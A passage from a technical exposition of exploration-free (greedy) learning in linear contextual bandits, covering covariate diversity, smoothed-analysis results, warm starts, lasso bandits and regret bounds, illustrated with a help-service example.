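The last step converts errors into regret. With predictions off by about $1/\sqrt t$, the service can choose wrongly only for users for whom the two replies differ by about that much or less. The margin condition makes such users a share of order $1/\sqrt t$, and each of them loses at most about $1/\sqrt t$. The expected loss in round $t$ is thus of order $1/t$, and $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T$ is roughly $\log T$. (The full proof also has to cover unusually large errors. It slices the contexts into bands by the true difference between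 the actions and shows that mistakes become rapidly less likely in the outer bands.)

Covariate diversity also removes the decoys that Slivkins and colleagues say cause the greedy algorithm to fail. If a policy takes each action on contexts that span all $d$ directions, only the true weights correctly predict every reward it reveals.

### Is logarithmic regret the best possible?

Under covariate diversity, order $\log T$ is the best possible rate for regret. Goldenshluger and Zeevi proved that no algorithm can keep regret below this order on every problem in their class. Their model includes a constant term, which covariate diversity rules out, so the result does not carry over automatically. But Bastani and colleagues observe that the contexts used in the proof do satisfy covariate diversity, so the lower bound still applies.

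The rate depends on the margin condition, for greedy and exploring learners alike. Suppose the share of users within $\kappa$ of the boundary is at most of order $\kappa^\alpha$. Under covariate diversity, the greedy algorithm then has the following regret with two actions:

| Exponent α | Users near the boundary | Greedy regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit on their number | $\sqrt T$ |
| between 0 and 1 | many | $T^{(1-\alpha)/2}$ |
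| 1 | the ordinary margin condition | $\log T$ |
| above 1 | very few or none | a constant |

*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* (2021) reviews the lower bounds for bandit algorithms of any kind and reports order $\sqrt T$ for α = 0 and $\log T$ for α = 1. So the margin condition makes the problem easier for all algorithms, including those that explore, while covariate diversity is the assumption that replaces exploratory actions.

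The number of mistakes grows faster than the logarithmic regret. Goldenshluger and Zeevi point out that in this problem even an optimal policy takes the inferior action about $\sqrt T$ times. On the disk, with rating noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, a large-sample approximation suggests that roughly 1,000 of the first million users get the worse reply. These users lose only about 6 points in total, because nearly all of them would have rated the two replies almost the same.

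The theorem also extends beyond linear rewards. Suppose users only report whether a reply solved their problem, and the probability of success is an increasing function of $x^\top\beta_i$, as in logistic regression. The action with the highest score $x^\top\hat\beta_i$ then also has the highest estimated success rate, so the greedy choices still form half-spaces and the first two steps of the proof are unchanged. The estimates are less accurate where the function is flat, because changing the weights there hardly affects the success rate. Li and colleagues describe the existing results on exploration-free learning as confined to linear rewards. That is slightly too strict, but the extension still requires the company to know the shape of the function.

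### How large the constants are

The last line of the proof gives the bound in full:

$$R_T\le A\,(1+\log T)+2b_{\max}x_{\max}\Big(1+\frac{80\,d\,x_{\max}^2}{\lambda_0}\Big),\qquad A=128\,d\,(\log d)^{3/2}\,\bar C\,C_0\Big(\frac{\sigma x_{\max}^2}{\lambda_0}\Big)^2.$$

Here $\bar C$ depends only on the number of features $d$ and lies between 1/3 and 52. (The theorem as stated multiplies the second term by $\bar C$ as well, which makes little difference below.)

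For the disk with $\sigma = 0.5$ and two weight vectors of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions, $d=2$, $x_{\max}=1$, $b_{\max}=0.5$, $\lambda_0=1/8$, $C_0=4/\pi$ and $\bar C\approx 51.8$, which makes $A$ about 156,000. No user can lose more than 1 point, so total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $T$. The bound is larger than $T$ for the first 2.5 million rounds, so it is uninformative until then. A service that tossed a coin for every user would lose about 0.21 points per round, and the theorem does not guarantee that greedy learning does better than this until about 12.8 million rounds.

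The greedy algorithm itself does far better than this on the disk. The last column below uses the standard large-sample approximation for least squares, which ignores the unsettled early rounds.

| Two replies, users on the disk, σ = 0.5 | Guarantee in the proof | Large-sample approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who get each reply | at least 12.5% | 50% |
| Least variation in one reply's data after 1,700 rounds | 53 | 212 |
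| Rounds until one reply's weights are within 0.1 of the truth, with 99% probability | 614,000 | 1,800 |
| Regret added by each tenfold increase in rounds | 359,000 | 1 |

Each step of the proof loses some accuracy to cover every distribution that meets the conditions, and these losses multiply. The theorem is good evidence about how regret grows, but a company can't use it to estimate how many users its service will need before it has learned.

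### A constant term breaks the condition

The line on the disk always passes through the centre because the model gives both replies the same expected rating for the average user. This is a strong assumption, since most regression models have an *intercept*, a constant that allows one action to be better than another even for the average user. In the notation used here, an intercept is an extra entry in the context vector that always equals 1. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that adding it violates covariate diversity.

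Suppose the service observes only the user's experience $z$, which is uniform between −1 and 1, so that the context is $X=(1,z)$. Short replies are worth 0 to everyone, and the service knows this. Walk-throughs are worth $0.2+0.5z$, so they are better for the 70 per cent of users with $z$ above −0.4. But after some bad early ratings, the service estimates the value of walk-throughs at $-0.6+0.5z$.

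Even for the most experienced user, at $z=1$, the service predicts −0.1 for a walk-through. It therefore sends short replies to everyone and never gets another rating that could correct the estimate. The average loss per round is

$$\frac12\int_{-0.4}^{1}(0.2+0.5z)\,dz=0.245.$$

That is more than the service would gain by sending everybody a walk-through, which is worth 0.2 on average.

The contexts here all lie on one side of the service's dividing line. With $u=(-0.6,\,0.5)$, $X^\top u$ is negative for every user, so the matrix in the diversity condition is zero. This happens even though the contexts vary enough in the ordinary sense, with a minimum eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$ of 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the disk. Centring the features or the ratings would not help, because the service is wrong about the difference between the two replies for the average user.

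The service could have recovered from a smaller error. If it had estimated $-0.4+0.5z$, the tenth of users with $z$ above 0.8 would still have received walk-throughs, and their ratings would eventually have corrected both weights. The correction would have been slow because those users have such similar values of $z$. In the direction in which they vary least, information would have accumulated almost 700 times more slowly than it does on the disk.

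The meaning of "diverse contexts" also varies between papers. *Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Diverse Contexts* (2020) proves that regret can stay bounded under a different diversity condition, but its simulations suggest that a greedy strategy may not work well there. Before relying on a result that varied users help a learner, a company should check which kind of variation the result requires and which algorithm it applies to.

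### More than two actions

The theorem also covers only two actions, where the contexts in which an action looks best always fill a half-space. With more actions, those contexts fill only the overlap of several half-spaces, which can be very thin or empty.

Suppose the service has users on the disk and four kinds of reply. It knows the weights of three of them, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These point in evenly spaced directions, so every user has at least one reply with a positive predicted rating. The fourth reply has true weights of (1.5, 0) and is the best choice for 37 per cent of users. But the service has too few ratings of it to estimate its weights, so it leaves them at the starting value of (0, 0) and predicts a rating of 0 for every user. The fourth reply therefore never has the highest predicted rating, and the service loses about 0.095 per round for ever, even though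 the same users would have caused no difficulty if there were only two replies.

For such cases, Bastani and colleagues prove a weaker result: the greedy algorithm has logarithmic regret with at least a certain probability that depends on the problem. The learner first tries each action $m$ times on randomly chosen users, where $m$ does not grow with $T$. A milder condition replaces covariate diversity. Each action must either be worse than the best one by at least $h$ in every context, or beat all the others by more than $h$ on a set of contexts that vary by at least $\lambda_1$ in every direction. The intercept example meets this condition with $h=0.1$. Walk-throughs are better by more than $h$ when $z$ is above −0.2, and short replies are better by more than $h$ when $z$ is below −0.6.

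The argument runs as follows. If every estimated weight vector is within $h/(2x_{\max})$ of the truth, then every prediction is within $h/2$ of the truth. An action that is better than the rest by more than $h$ must then also look best, so the learner takes it throughout its own set of contexts, which vary enough to keep improving its estimate. The probability of success is at least the probability that the estimates start this close and never leave. In its simplified form, the bound is

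$$1-\frac{3Kd\,e^{-D\,k\,m}}{1-e^{-D}},\qquad D=\min\Big\{\frac{0.153\,\lambda_1}{x_{\max}^2},\ \frac{\lambda_1^2h^2}{32\,d\,\sigma^2x_{\max}^4}\Big\},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions that are best for somebody.

The full version of the bound rises with more initial trials, larger leads $h$ and more variation $\lambda_1$ where each action is best, and falls with noisier rewards and more actions. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the bound approaches the probability that the initial trials of every action cover all $d$ directions.

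Numerically, though, the simplified bound is even less useful than the one for two actions. In their example with three actions on the disk, Bastani and colleagues take $h=0.3$ and $\lambda_1\approx0.025$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the simplified bound is negative until each action has had about 1.5 million random trials, which would defeat the purpose of not exploring. They call their bounds "very conservative" and, rather than suggest relying on them, propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that monitors its own data and starts to explore only if greedy learning appears to be failing.

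More recent work uses the same pattern, in which reasonably good estimates produce varied data, which in turn keep the estimates good. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves, for a problem with two actions, that the data on each action grow by at least a fixed amount per round in every direction. This holds only after an initial period and while the estimates stay within a given set. The guaranteed amount also shrinks with the square of the number of features.

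### Does every action have to be the best one for many users?

Kannan and colleagues took their inspiration from the theorem but call its conditions "restrictive". Their main objection follows from the first step of the proof. Under covariate diversity, every linear policy gives each action to at least a fixed share of users. The best policy is itself linear, so each of the two actions must be the right one for at least that share. (An action that would harm everybody therefore cannot occur in a problem that meets the condition.)

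Many real actions are rarely the right choice. Suppose the help service can either answer a question itself or hand the user over to a human expert, and the expert is the better choice for one user in a thousand. With contexts no longer than 1, $\lambda_0$ can then be at most 0.001, which is at least 125 times smaller than on the disk. Since $A$ has $\lambda_0^2$ in the denominator, it grows by a factor of at least 15,625 if nothing else changes, to more than 2 billion. The theorem then no longer gives the company a practical reason to expect the greedy algorithm to succeed, although the bound is so loose that the algorithm may still work.

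Kannan and colleagues also object that the condition gives a very weak guarantee when the random variation is small. In their setting, an adversary chooses the contexts, and each coordinate then receives a random disturbance with standard deviation $\sigma$ (which is separate from the noise in the rewards). Suppose that every context the adversary chooses is one unit away from the learner's boundary and that $\sigma=0.1$. A context can cross the boundary only if the disturbance reaches ten standard deviations, which happens with probability about $10^{-23}$. The diversity constant is then almost zero, so the regret bound is enormous. They therefore drop the requirement that every action keep coming up whatever the estimates are, and require only that the contexts vary in the rounds when the learner chooses a given action.

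## Is a small amount of random variation in the contexts enough?

Covariate diversity fails when nearly all users fall on one side of the learner's boundary. Kannan and colleagues asked how much randomness it would take to fix this. They used *smoothed analysis*, which Spielman and Teng had invented to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is usually fast, even though it takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems. Spielman and Teng proved that adding a little random noise to any problem brings the expected running time down to a polynomial. The slow problems are so finely tuned that a small change makes them easy. Perhaps the problems on which greedy learners lock in are just as finely tuned.

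In the bandit version, an adversary who has seen everything so far picks a context vector of length at most 1 for each action, and independent, normally distributed disturbances with standard deviation $\sigma$ are then added. An action's expected reward depends on its disturbed vector, so the disturbance has to be a real difference between cases. A company could not create it by adding random numbers to its records, since users' ratings would not respond to them. Real traffic may not contain such disturbances. One NeurIPS reviewer of Kannan and colleagues' paper asked whether the model was reasonable and complained that the paper never addressed this. Another thought the paper's assumptions were much more general than those of earlier work.

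### With shared weights, no initial data are needed

In the shared-parameter model, a small disturbance is enough to let a greedy learner correct an error that it would otherwise never correct. For example, the help service never sends videos because it estimates the second weight as −1 instead of 1. Without the disturbance, ratings of text replies cannot correct this estimate, because the second entry of a text reply's vector is always 0.

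Now let $\sigma = 0.1$, as if text replies differed slightly in how much they resemble a video. Every rating of a text reply then contains a little information about the second weight. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate of that weight has a standard error of $0.5/(0.1\sqrt n)$ after $n$ text replies, which is 0.5 after 100 replies and 0.1 after 2,500. Well before 2,500 replies, the service will predict a higher rating for videos than for text and start sending videos. With $\sigma = 0.05$, it would need four times as many text replies to reach the same accuracy.

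The general proof has to deal with a selection effect, because the learner tends to take actions whose disturbance happened to point in the direction that its current estimate $\hat\beta$ favours. The diversity condition therefore covers only the contexts of chosen actions. If the adversary picks $\mu$ and nature adds $e$, so that $x=\mu+e$, the condition is

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top \,\big|\, \hat\beta\cdot e\ge b\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0\qquad\text{for every } \hat\beta \text{ and every } b\le r\|\hat\beta\|.$$

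Here $b$ is how much the disturbance had to help the action for it to beat its best rival, and $r$ limits how large $b$ can be. Normally distributed disturbances meet the condition. Selection has no effect at right angles to $\hat\beta$, so the variance there is still $\sigma^2$. Along $\hat\beta$, selection cuts off the lower part of the distribution. If the action needed a disturbance of $z$ standard deviations to win, the remaining variance is about $\sigma^2/z^2$. In $T$ rounds the learner will hardly ever choose an action that needed more than $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ standard deviations, which is about 5 for a million rounds. So $\lambda_0$ is at least of order $\sigma^2/\ln T$.

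From here the argument resembles the one for covariate diversity. The data grow by about $\lambda_0$ per round in every direction, so after $t$ rounds the error in the weights is of order $\sqrt d/(\lambda_0\sqrt t)$, and the loss in one round is at most proportional to that error. Adding up over $T$ rounds gives, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

$$R_T\le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{Td}}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

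The learner needs no initial data. Without a margin condition, the rate is $\sqrt T$ rather than $\log T$.

Halving $\sigma$ multiplies this bound by four. The guaranteed average loss per round is proportional to $1/(\sigma^2\sqrt T)$, so the learner then needs 16 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average. The constants are again very large. With two features, two actions, $\sigma = 0.04$, rating noise of variance 1, 99 per cent confidence and $\lambda_0 = \sigma^2/(2\ln T)$, the bound exceeds the greatest possible regret for more than $10^{15}$ rounds.

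### With separate weights, the learner needs a warm start

When each action has its own weights, a disturbance to the context of a short reply provides no information about walk-throughs. The diversity condition still ensures that the service learns about any reply it keeps sending, but not that it keeps sending the right ones. Kannan and colleagues add a *conditional margin* condition:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\beta\cdot e> b+\alpha\|\beta\| \,\big|\, \beta\cdot e\ge b\big]\ge\gamma\qquad\text{for every } b\le r\|\beta\|.$$

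The condition is that whenever an action is best, it is best by a clear lead $\alpha$ with probability at least $\gamma$. Normal disturbances satisfy this with $\gamma = 1/20$ and $\alpha=\sigma^2/r$. If the learner's predictions are accurate to within half of that lead, an action that is best by the lead also looks best to the learner. The learner therefore takes each action in at least about one in 20 of the rounds in which it is best, leaving aside rounds with extreme disturbances.

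This removes the main objection to covariate diversity. The human expert who is the right choice for one user in a thousand no longer has to look best for a fixed share of all users. The service calls on the expert less often and learns about the expert more slowly, but an action that is rarely best contributes little to regret.

The argument only works if the predictions are accurate to begin with, and that accuracy has to come from a warm start. Given one, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{TKd}/\sigma^2$ with high probability, again up to logarithmic factors. The number of examples of each action that the theorem asks for is of order

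$$n=\frac{d}{\sigma^{12}\,\min_j\|\beta_j\|^2},$$

times a logarithmic factor. The twelfth power arises as follows. To remove $T$ from the formula, the proof replaces $r$ by a constant, which leaves a lead of order $\sigma^2$ and variation $\lambda_0$ of order $\sigma^4$. After $n$ examples the error is about $1/(\sigma^4\sqrt n)$. For this to be smaller than $\sigma^2$, $\sqrt n$ must exceed $1/\sigma^6$.

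Halving $\sigma$ therefore multiplies the prescribed warm start by $2^{12}$, or 4,096. With two features, weight vectors of length 0.5, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the unspecified constant set to 1, the formula gives 8 trillion examples of each action. No company could follow this prescription, but the result is useful because it shows that a warm start of fixed size can be enough. A version for larger disturbances has $\sigma^6$ in place of $\sigma^{12}$, but its warm start grows with $(\log T)^3$.

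Even then, the theorem holds only with high probability. If that probability is 99 per cent, one service in a hundred may still lock in and lose a fixed amount per round for ever, so *expected* regret can be linear. To make expected regret sublinear, the warm start has to grow with $\log T$, and Kannan and colleagues note that some growth of this kind is unavoidable.

### What happens when the warm start is too small

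Kannan and colleagues also proved that the learner needs a larger warm start as $\sigma$ shrinks. Their example, which needs no adversary, has one feature and two actions. Each action has a true weight of 1, but the learner is not told that the weights are equal. Before the disturbance, the first action always has the context 1 and the second has $1-1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of warm-start examples of each action. The first action is better by $1/\sqrt n$, which is also the typical error of an average of $n$ ratings with variance 1.

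1. With some fixed probability, the warm start underrates the first action and overrates the second by enough to reverse their order.
2. If $\sigma$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, the disturbances are almost certain never to bridge the difference between the two predictions in $T$ rounds. They therefore never make the first action look best by accident.
3. The learner takes the second action, and its estimate for that action falls towards the truth. With fixed probability the estimate dips well below the truth in only a few rounds, of order $n^{2/3}$.
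4. During such a dip the learner may take the first action, but not often enough to matter. It already has $n$ examples of that action, and would need about $n$ more to move the estimate by $1/\sqrt n$.
5. In nearly all rounds, then, the learner takes the worse action and loses about $1/\sqrt n$.

For warm starts of up to $1/(100\,\sigma^2\ln(T/100))$ examples, the theorem gives regret of order $T/\sqrt n$ with constant probability. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples this threshold. The number of warm-start examples actually needed may lie anywhere between order $1/\sigma^2$ and order $1/\sigma^{12}$.

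The "constant probability" in the proof is practically zero, because the argument starts from an estimate that is 120 standard errors too high. But the actual risk is substantial. Suppose the help service has 100 ratings of each reply, short replies are worth 1 and walk-throughs 0.9, and $\sigma = 0.001$. If ratings are normally distributed with variance 1, a direct calculation shows that the service settles on walk-throughs about 11 per cent of the time. When it does, it loses 0.1 per round, or about 100,000 points over a million rounds.

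With a larger disturbance, the service would have recovered from its mistake. If $\sigma$ were 0.1, the short reply would still look better for about a fifth of users even if the service had underestimated its weight by 0.2, and the service could use their ratings to correct the estimate.

The second lower bound concerns actions whose rewards are all small, so that noise easily hides the difference between them. Both contexts are 1 before the disturbance, and the weights are $10\varepsilon$ and $8\varepsilon$. With a warm start of at most $1/(2\varepsilon)$ examples, the estimates can be in the wrong order and so far apart that only a disturbance of at least 1/3 could reverse them. Such a disturbance has a probability of at most $2e^{-1/(18\sigma^2)}$ per round, so the learner can take the worse action for about $e^{1/(18\sigma^2)}$ rounds in a row. This is about 260 rounds for $\sigma =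 0.1$ and 4.5 billion for $\sigma = 0.05$. Normal disturbances have no upper limit, so one will eventually be large enough to make the learner choose the better action, but this can take longer than the lifetime of any product.

### How close greedy comes to the best algorithm

Raghavan and colleagues showed that in the shared-parameter model with disturbances, an algorithm that explores cannot do much better than the greedy one on any particular problem. A bound of order $\sqrt T$ for the greedy algorithm is not enough to show this, because that order is the best worst-case guarantee *without* disturbances, and an algorithm that explores might do much better with them.

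They measure *Bayesian regret*, in which nature draws the weights $\theta$ from a prior and regret is averaged over that draw. Their greedy learner works in *batches*, which means that it updates its estimate only once every $Y$ rounds. If any other algorithm has Bayesian regret $R_0(T)$ on a given problem, the batched greedy learner that uses the prior has regret of at most

$$Y\cdot R_0(T/Y)+\tilde O(1/T)$$

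on the same problem, provided that $Y$ is at least of order $1/\sigma^2$, times logarithmic factors. If the best algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt T$, this bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt Y$. If the best regret is logarithmic, the factor is at most $Y$. In both cases the rate of growth stays the same apart from logarithms.

The proof shows that the greedy learner collects all the information another algorithm would have, only more slowly. For example, the service whose true weights for detail and reading time are (0.5, −0.3) has one rating of a reply at (0.2, 0.1), with expected value 0.07, and one of a reply at (0.9, 0.8), with expected value 0.21. It has no rating of a reply at (0.55, 0.45), but that point is halfway between the other two, so the average of their ratings has the right expected value, 0.14. If each rating has noise of variance 1, the average has noise of variance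 1/2, and adding artificial noise of variance 1/2 produces a number with exactly the distribution of a real rating. This calculation doesn't require knowing the weights.

The general argument has three steps:

1. The disturbances make the contexts chosen within a batch vary in every direction. If the batch is long enough, any context that might occur is a weighted sum of contexts from the batch, with weights whose squares add up to at most 1. The batch can therefore simulate one rating of *any* action.
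2. Each batch thus provides the material for one round of any other algorithm. After $t$ rounds, the greedy learner has enough data to replay $t/Y$ rounds of its competitor.
3. The greedy learner takes the action with the highest expected reward given its data. Its competitor's choice is one it could have worked out from the same data, so on average its own choice is at least as good.

This simulation exists only in the proof. It requires the learner to update in batches. If the learner updated after every rating, the noise in one rating would influence which contexts came next, and the simulated ratings would no longer behave like fresh ones.

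If the prior is normal and not too concentrated, a greedy learner that uses ordinary least squares, without using the prior, does almost as well as the Bayesian one. After $t$ rounds their estimates differ by only about $1/t$, although both are typically about $1/\sqrt t$ from the truth. Over $T$ rounds these differences add up to order $\log T$.

The proof requires long batches. For two features, two actions, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a run of a million rounds, its formula gives a batch length of about 4.5 million rounds, so the learner would never update. In a run of 100 million rounds, it would update about ten times.

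### Disturbances that break ties, and disturbances that do not

Raghavan and colleagues also found that it matters whether the disturbances affect each action separately. If they do, exact ties between actions are rare. With a fixed number of actions, the two best are within $\gamma$ of each other in at most a share of order $\gamma/\sigma$ of rounds. For a fixed $\sigma$, mistakes that cost less than $\gamma$ therefore add up to at most order $T\gamma^2$. For an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, the *squares* of the losses add up to only about $\log T$, so mistakes that cost more than $\gamma$ add up to at most about $(\log T)/\gamma$. With $\gamma=T^{-1/3}$ both amounts are of order $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithms. By the simulation argument the greedy learner inherits this rate. (The theorem also needs a prior that seldom puts $\theta$ close to zero, where all actions would be nearly tied.)

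For a million rounds, with constants set to 1, $T^{1/3}$ is 100 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. Raghavan and colleagues do not know whether $T^{1/3}$ is the best possible rate.

If the same disturbance affects every action, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt T$. Let the two actions have contexts (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the true weights be either $(1+\delta, 1)$ or $(1, 1+\delta)$ with equal probability. A common disturbance raises or lowers both expected rewards together, as when a user in a good mood rates everything more highly, so the difference between them is always $\delta$. Any learner needs about $1/\delta^2$ rounds to find out which action is better. If $\delta$ is about $1/\sqrt T$, the learner picks the worse action in a constant fraction of the $T$ rounds and loses $\delta$ each time, for a total of about $\sqrt T$. The greedy learner still matches the best algorithm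 here, but even the best algorithm learns more slowly than it could if each action had its own disturbance.

These stronger results come at a price:

| | Kannan and colleagues, shared weights | Kannan and colleagues, separate weights | Raghavan and colleagues, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts before the disturbance | Chosen by an adversary | Chosen by an adversary | Drawn from one fixed distribution |
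| Data needed beforehand | None | Warm start for every action | None |
| Updates | Every round | Every round | Once per batch |
| Regret holds | For any true weights, with high probability | For any true weights, with high probability | On average over a prior |
| Regret, up to logarithms | $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$ | $\sqrt{TKd}/\sigma^2$ | Close to the best possible on each problem |

A company can't rely on the last column if its users change from month to month. The proof replays a competitor's rounds at a slower pace, and this comparison is fair only if early and late users come from the same distribution.

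### Who bears the warm start

Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start can be seen as an exploration phase, but they note that its length does not depend on $T$, whereas an explore-first algorithm normally has to explore for longer the longer it will run. The reviewer who doubted the disturbances also called the results for separate weights much weaker, since they require "some forced exploration of all arms", and suggested that only excessive exploration needs to be avoided.

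With 100 ratings of each reply, the 100 help service users who got a walk-through lost 10 points between them, and the service then had an 11 per cent chance of settling on the wrong reply. With 1,000 ratings of each, the 1,000 users who got one would have lost 100 points, and the chance would have been about 3 in 10,000. Over a million later rounds, the longer warm start reduces the expected loss from lock-in from about 11,500 points to about 32. Giving 900 more people the worse reply is clearly worthwhile in total, but the benefit goes to other users.

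Exploring beforehand has advantages over exploring on live traffic. A hospital can collect the data for its warm start in a clinical trial, with volunteers who have agreed to take part and doctors who can stop it. But a company that promises never to experiment on its users may be relying on experiments on other people, or on earlier users who were never asked. Exploration also becomes necessary again if the help service adds a third kind of reply, with its own weights, after release. The service has no data on that reply, so some users will have to receive it before anyone knows whether it is better.

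## Which kinds of contexts and features are varied enough?

Normal disturbances and users spread evenly over a disk make proofs easier, but real features often have other distributions. For example, the number of days since a user's last visit is never negative, and a tag on a reply is either present or absent. Later work has extended the list of suitable contexts, mostly for the shared-parameter model.

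### Densities that change gradually

Instead of assuming a particular distribution, Kim and Oh (2024), in *Local Anti-Concentration Class*, limit how steeply the density of the contexts may rise or fall. Join the context vectors of all $K$ actions in a round into one long vector $x$, and let $f$ be its density. The *Local Anti-Concentration* condition is

$$\|\nabla \log f(x)\|_\infty\le \mathcal L(\|x\|_\infty)\qquad\text{for every } x,$$

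where $\mathcal L$ is a polynomial that never decreases. In words, a small step along any coordinate can change the density only by a limited percentage, and this limit can loosen only polynomially as $x$ moves away from zero.

The condition is easy to check for a single coordinate. For a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the left-hand side is $|x|/\sigma^2$. It is constant for an exponential distribution, zero for a uniform distribution, and never more than 1 for a standard Cauchy distribution. The Laplace and Student's t distributions also qualify. The regret theorem also requires contexts to be bounded or to have tails about as thin as an exponential distribution's, so it covers Cauchy and Student's t contexts only if they are truncated.

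The condition suits greedy learning because it still holds within the set of contexts in which a given action looks best. If $A$ is that set, the log density within it is $\log f(x)-\log P(A)$. The second term doesn't depend on $x$, so the gradient is the same as the gradient of $\log f(x)$.

A density that changes gradually also cannot pile up in one place. Suppose that along some direction the log density falls by at most $M$ per unit of distance. A density of $g$ at one point then implies a probability of at least $0.39\,g/M$ over the next $1/(2M)$ units, and since probabilities cannot exceed 1, $g$ is at most about $2.5M$. An interval of width $1/(5M)$ therefore holds no more than about half of the probability, and the rest provides variation. (The full proof also has to deal with selections that leave only a narrow slice of contexts.)

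The same upper bound on the density limits how often two actions are nearly tied, so Kim and Oh can prove a margin condition that earlier work had to assume. For unbounded contexts, the squared error in the weights after $t$ rounds is of order $d^2/t$, and the margin constant is of order $\sqrt d$. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss in one round, and summing over rounds gives regret of order $d^{2.5}$ times a power of $\log T$. This regret depends on the number of actions only through logarithms. For bounded contexts, regret grows at most polynomially in $d$ and the number of actions.

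Ignoring constants and logarithms, $d^{2.5}$ is smaller than the $d\sqrt T$ of a standard exploring algorithm only after about $d^3$ rounds, which is 8,000 rounds for 20 features and a billion for 1,000.

Contexts must be independent across rounds, but their distribution may change over time. The contexts of different actions in the same round may be correlated, but not perfectly. If one disturbance moves all the actions together, the joined vector has no density, so this result does not contradict the $\sqrt T$ lower bound for common disturbances. Separate weight vectors padded with zeros have no density either, so the theorem does not apply to them.

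Some distributions that look harmless also fail the condition. For example, the average of two independent uniform scores has a triangular density that falls to zero at both ends, where the gradient of its logarithm is unbounded. Greedy learning may still work in such cases, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Many features, few of which matter

Suppose the help service records 10,000 features of every reply and only five of them affect ratings. Least squares has no unique answer until there are at least as many ratings as features. The *lasso* can estimate the weights from far fewer ratings. It adds to the squared errors a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero.

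The lasso still needs the features that affect ratings to vary separately from other features. Suppose pictures add 0.4 to a reply's rating and tables of contents add nothing, but every reply the service sends has either both or neither. The weights (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) then fit the ratings equally well and incur the same penalty, so the lasso cannot identify which feature matters. Two irrelevant features that always appear together don't cause this problem, because both weights should be zero.

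The *compatibility condition* captures this difference. Let $S$ be the set of $s$ features that matter, $v$ an error in the weights, and $\Sigma$ the average of $xx^\top$ over the chosen contexts. The condition requires

$$v^\top\Sigma v\;\ge\;\frac{\phi^2}{s}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}|v_i|\Big)^2\qquad\text{whenever}\quad\sum_{i\notin S}|v_i|\le 3\sum_{i\in S}|v_i|.$$

Errors that fall almost entirely on irrelevant features are exempt. If the condition holds with the same constant $\phi>0$ whatever the greedy learner's estimates are, the leading term of its regret is proportional to

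$$\frac{s}{\phi^2}\sqrt{(4\log T+2\log d)\,T}.$$

Going from 100 features to 10,000 raises this term by only 7 per cent over a million rounds, if $s$ and $\phi$ stay the same.

Many lasso algorithms schedule random trials, and the right number depends on $s$, which nobody knows in advance. A greedy learner schedules no random trials, so it doesn't require $s$ as an input. But the first proofs for greedy lasso learners assumed *relaxed symmetry*, which means that whenever a set of contexts can occur, its mirror image through zero can also occur and is not vastly less or more likely. This assumption rules out features that are never negative.

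*New Classes of the Greedy-Applicable Arm Feature Distributions* (Ichikawa, Ito and colleagues, 2023) points out that shifting the features does not always help. Suppose replies have one tag for pictures and another for screenshots. Every screenshot is a picture, so the only possible values are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). No shift or rescaling of the two tags makes these three points symmetric around zero. A transformation that mixed the tags might, but it would destroy the sparsity that the lasso relies on.

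Ichikawa and colleagues prove that a greedy learner can cope with such features if one action's contexts are independent of the other actions' contexts and that action has a positive chance of being chosen whatever the estimates are. One such action is enough because the actions share the same weights. Its contexts may follow a mixture of normal distributions, a mixture of distributions that depend only on distance from a centre, or a discrete distribution whose values still vary enough after selection.

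Suppose the service chooses between two candidate replies drawn independently from a library in which the three tag combinations are equally common. Unlucky early ratings have made it rank replies with screenshots last. It still sends one whenever both candidates have screenshots, which is one round in nine, and those ratings eventually correct the mistake. With ten candidates, it would send one only when all ten have screenshots, which happens about once in 59,000 rounds. Both cases satisfy the theorem, but the second would correct the mistake too slowly to be of much use to a company. Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully explored how $\phi$ depends on the number of actions, the number of features or the shape of the distribution.

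They also prove that only part of the traffic needs suitable contexts. If a tenth of rounds come from a distribution on which greedy learning works, it works on all the traffic, because data from the other rounds can only add information. The guaranteed $\phi^2$ is then a tenth as large, so the leading term of the regret bound is ten times as large.

Lee, Hwang and Oh (2025), in *Lasso Bandit with Compatibility Condition on Optimal Arm*, use exploration so that they can assume less about the contexts. They find that earlier lasso bandits with one shared weight vector and regret polylogarithmic in $T$ and $d$ all impose extra diversity conditions. Their algorithm needs only a margin condition and a compatibility condition on the contexts of the *best* actions. The earlier diversity conditions imply this compatibility condition. The algorithm starts by choosing actions at random. Once its estimates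 are good enough, it mostly takes the best actions, and the contexts of those actions keep the estimates good.

An algorithm can also avoid forced exploration without being greedy. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* uses random features to avoid forced trials, but Lee and colleagues describe its algorithm as choosing actions optimistically.

### When the best actions supply the variation

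A learner can even stop exploring altogether if the best actions are varied enough. Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit*, study shared weights with finitely many contexts and a single best action in each. They show that regret can grow more slowly than $\log T$ if and only if the feature vectors of the best actions span the same space as those of all available actions. To rule out an inferior action, a learner needs information about the direction of that action's feature vector. If the best actions provide this information, the learner gets it just by taking them. Otherwise it has to keep taking inferior actions, about $\log T$ times in all.

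Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits*, name the condition HLS after its three originators. If $\phi^\star(x)$ is the feature vector of the best action in context $x$, HLS requires

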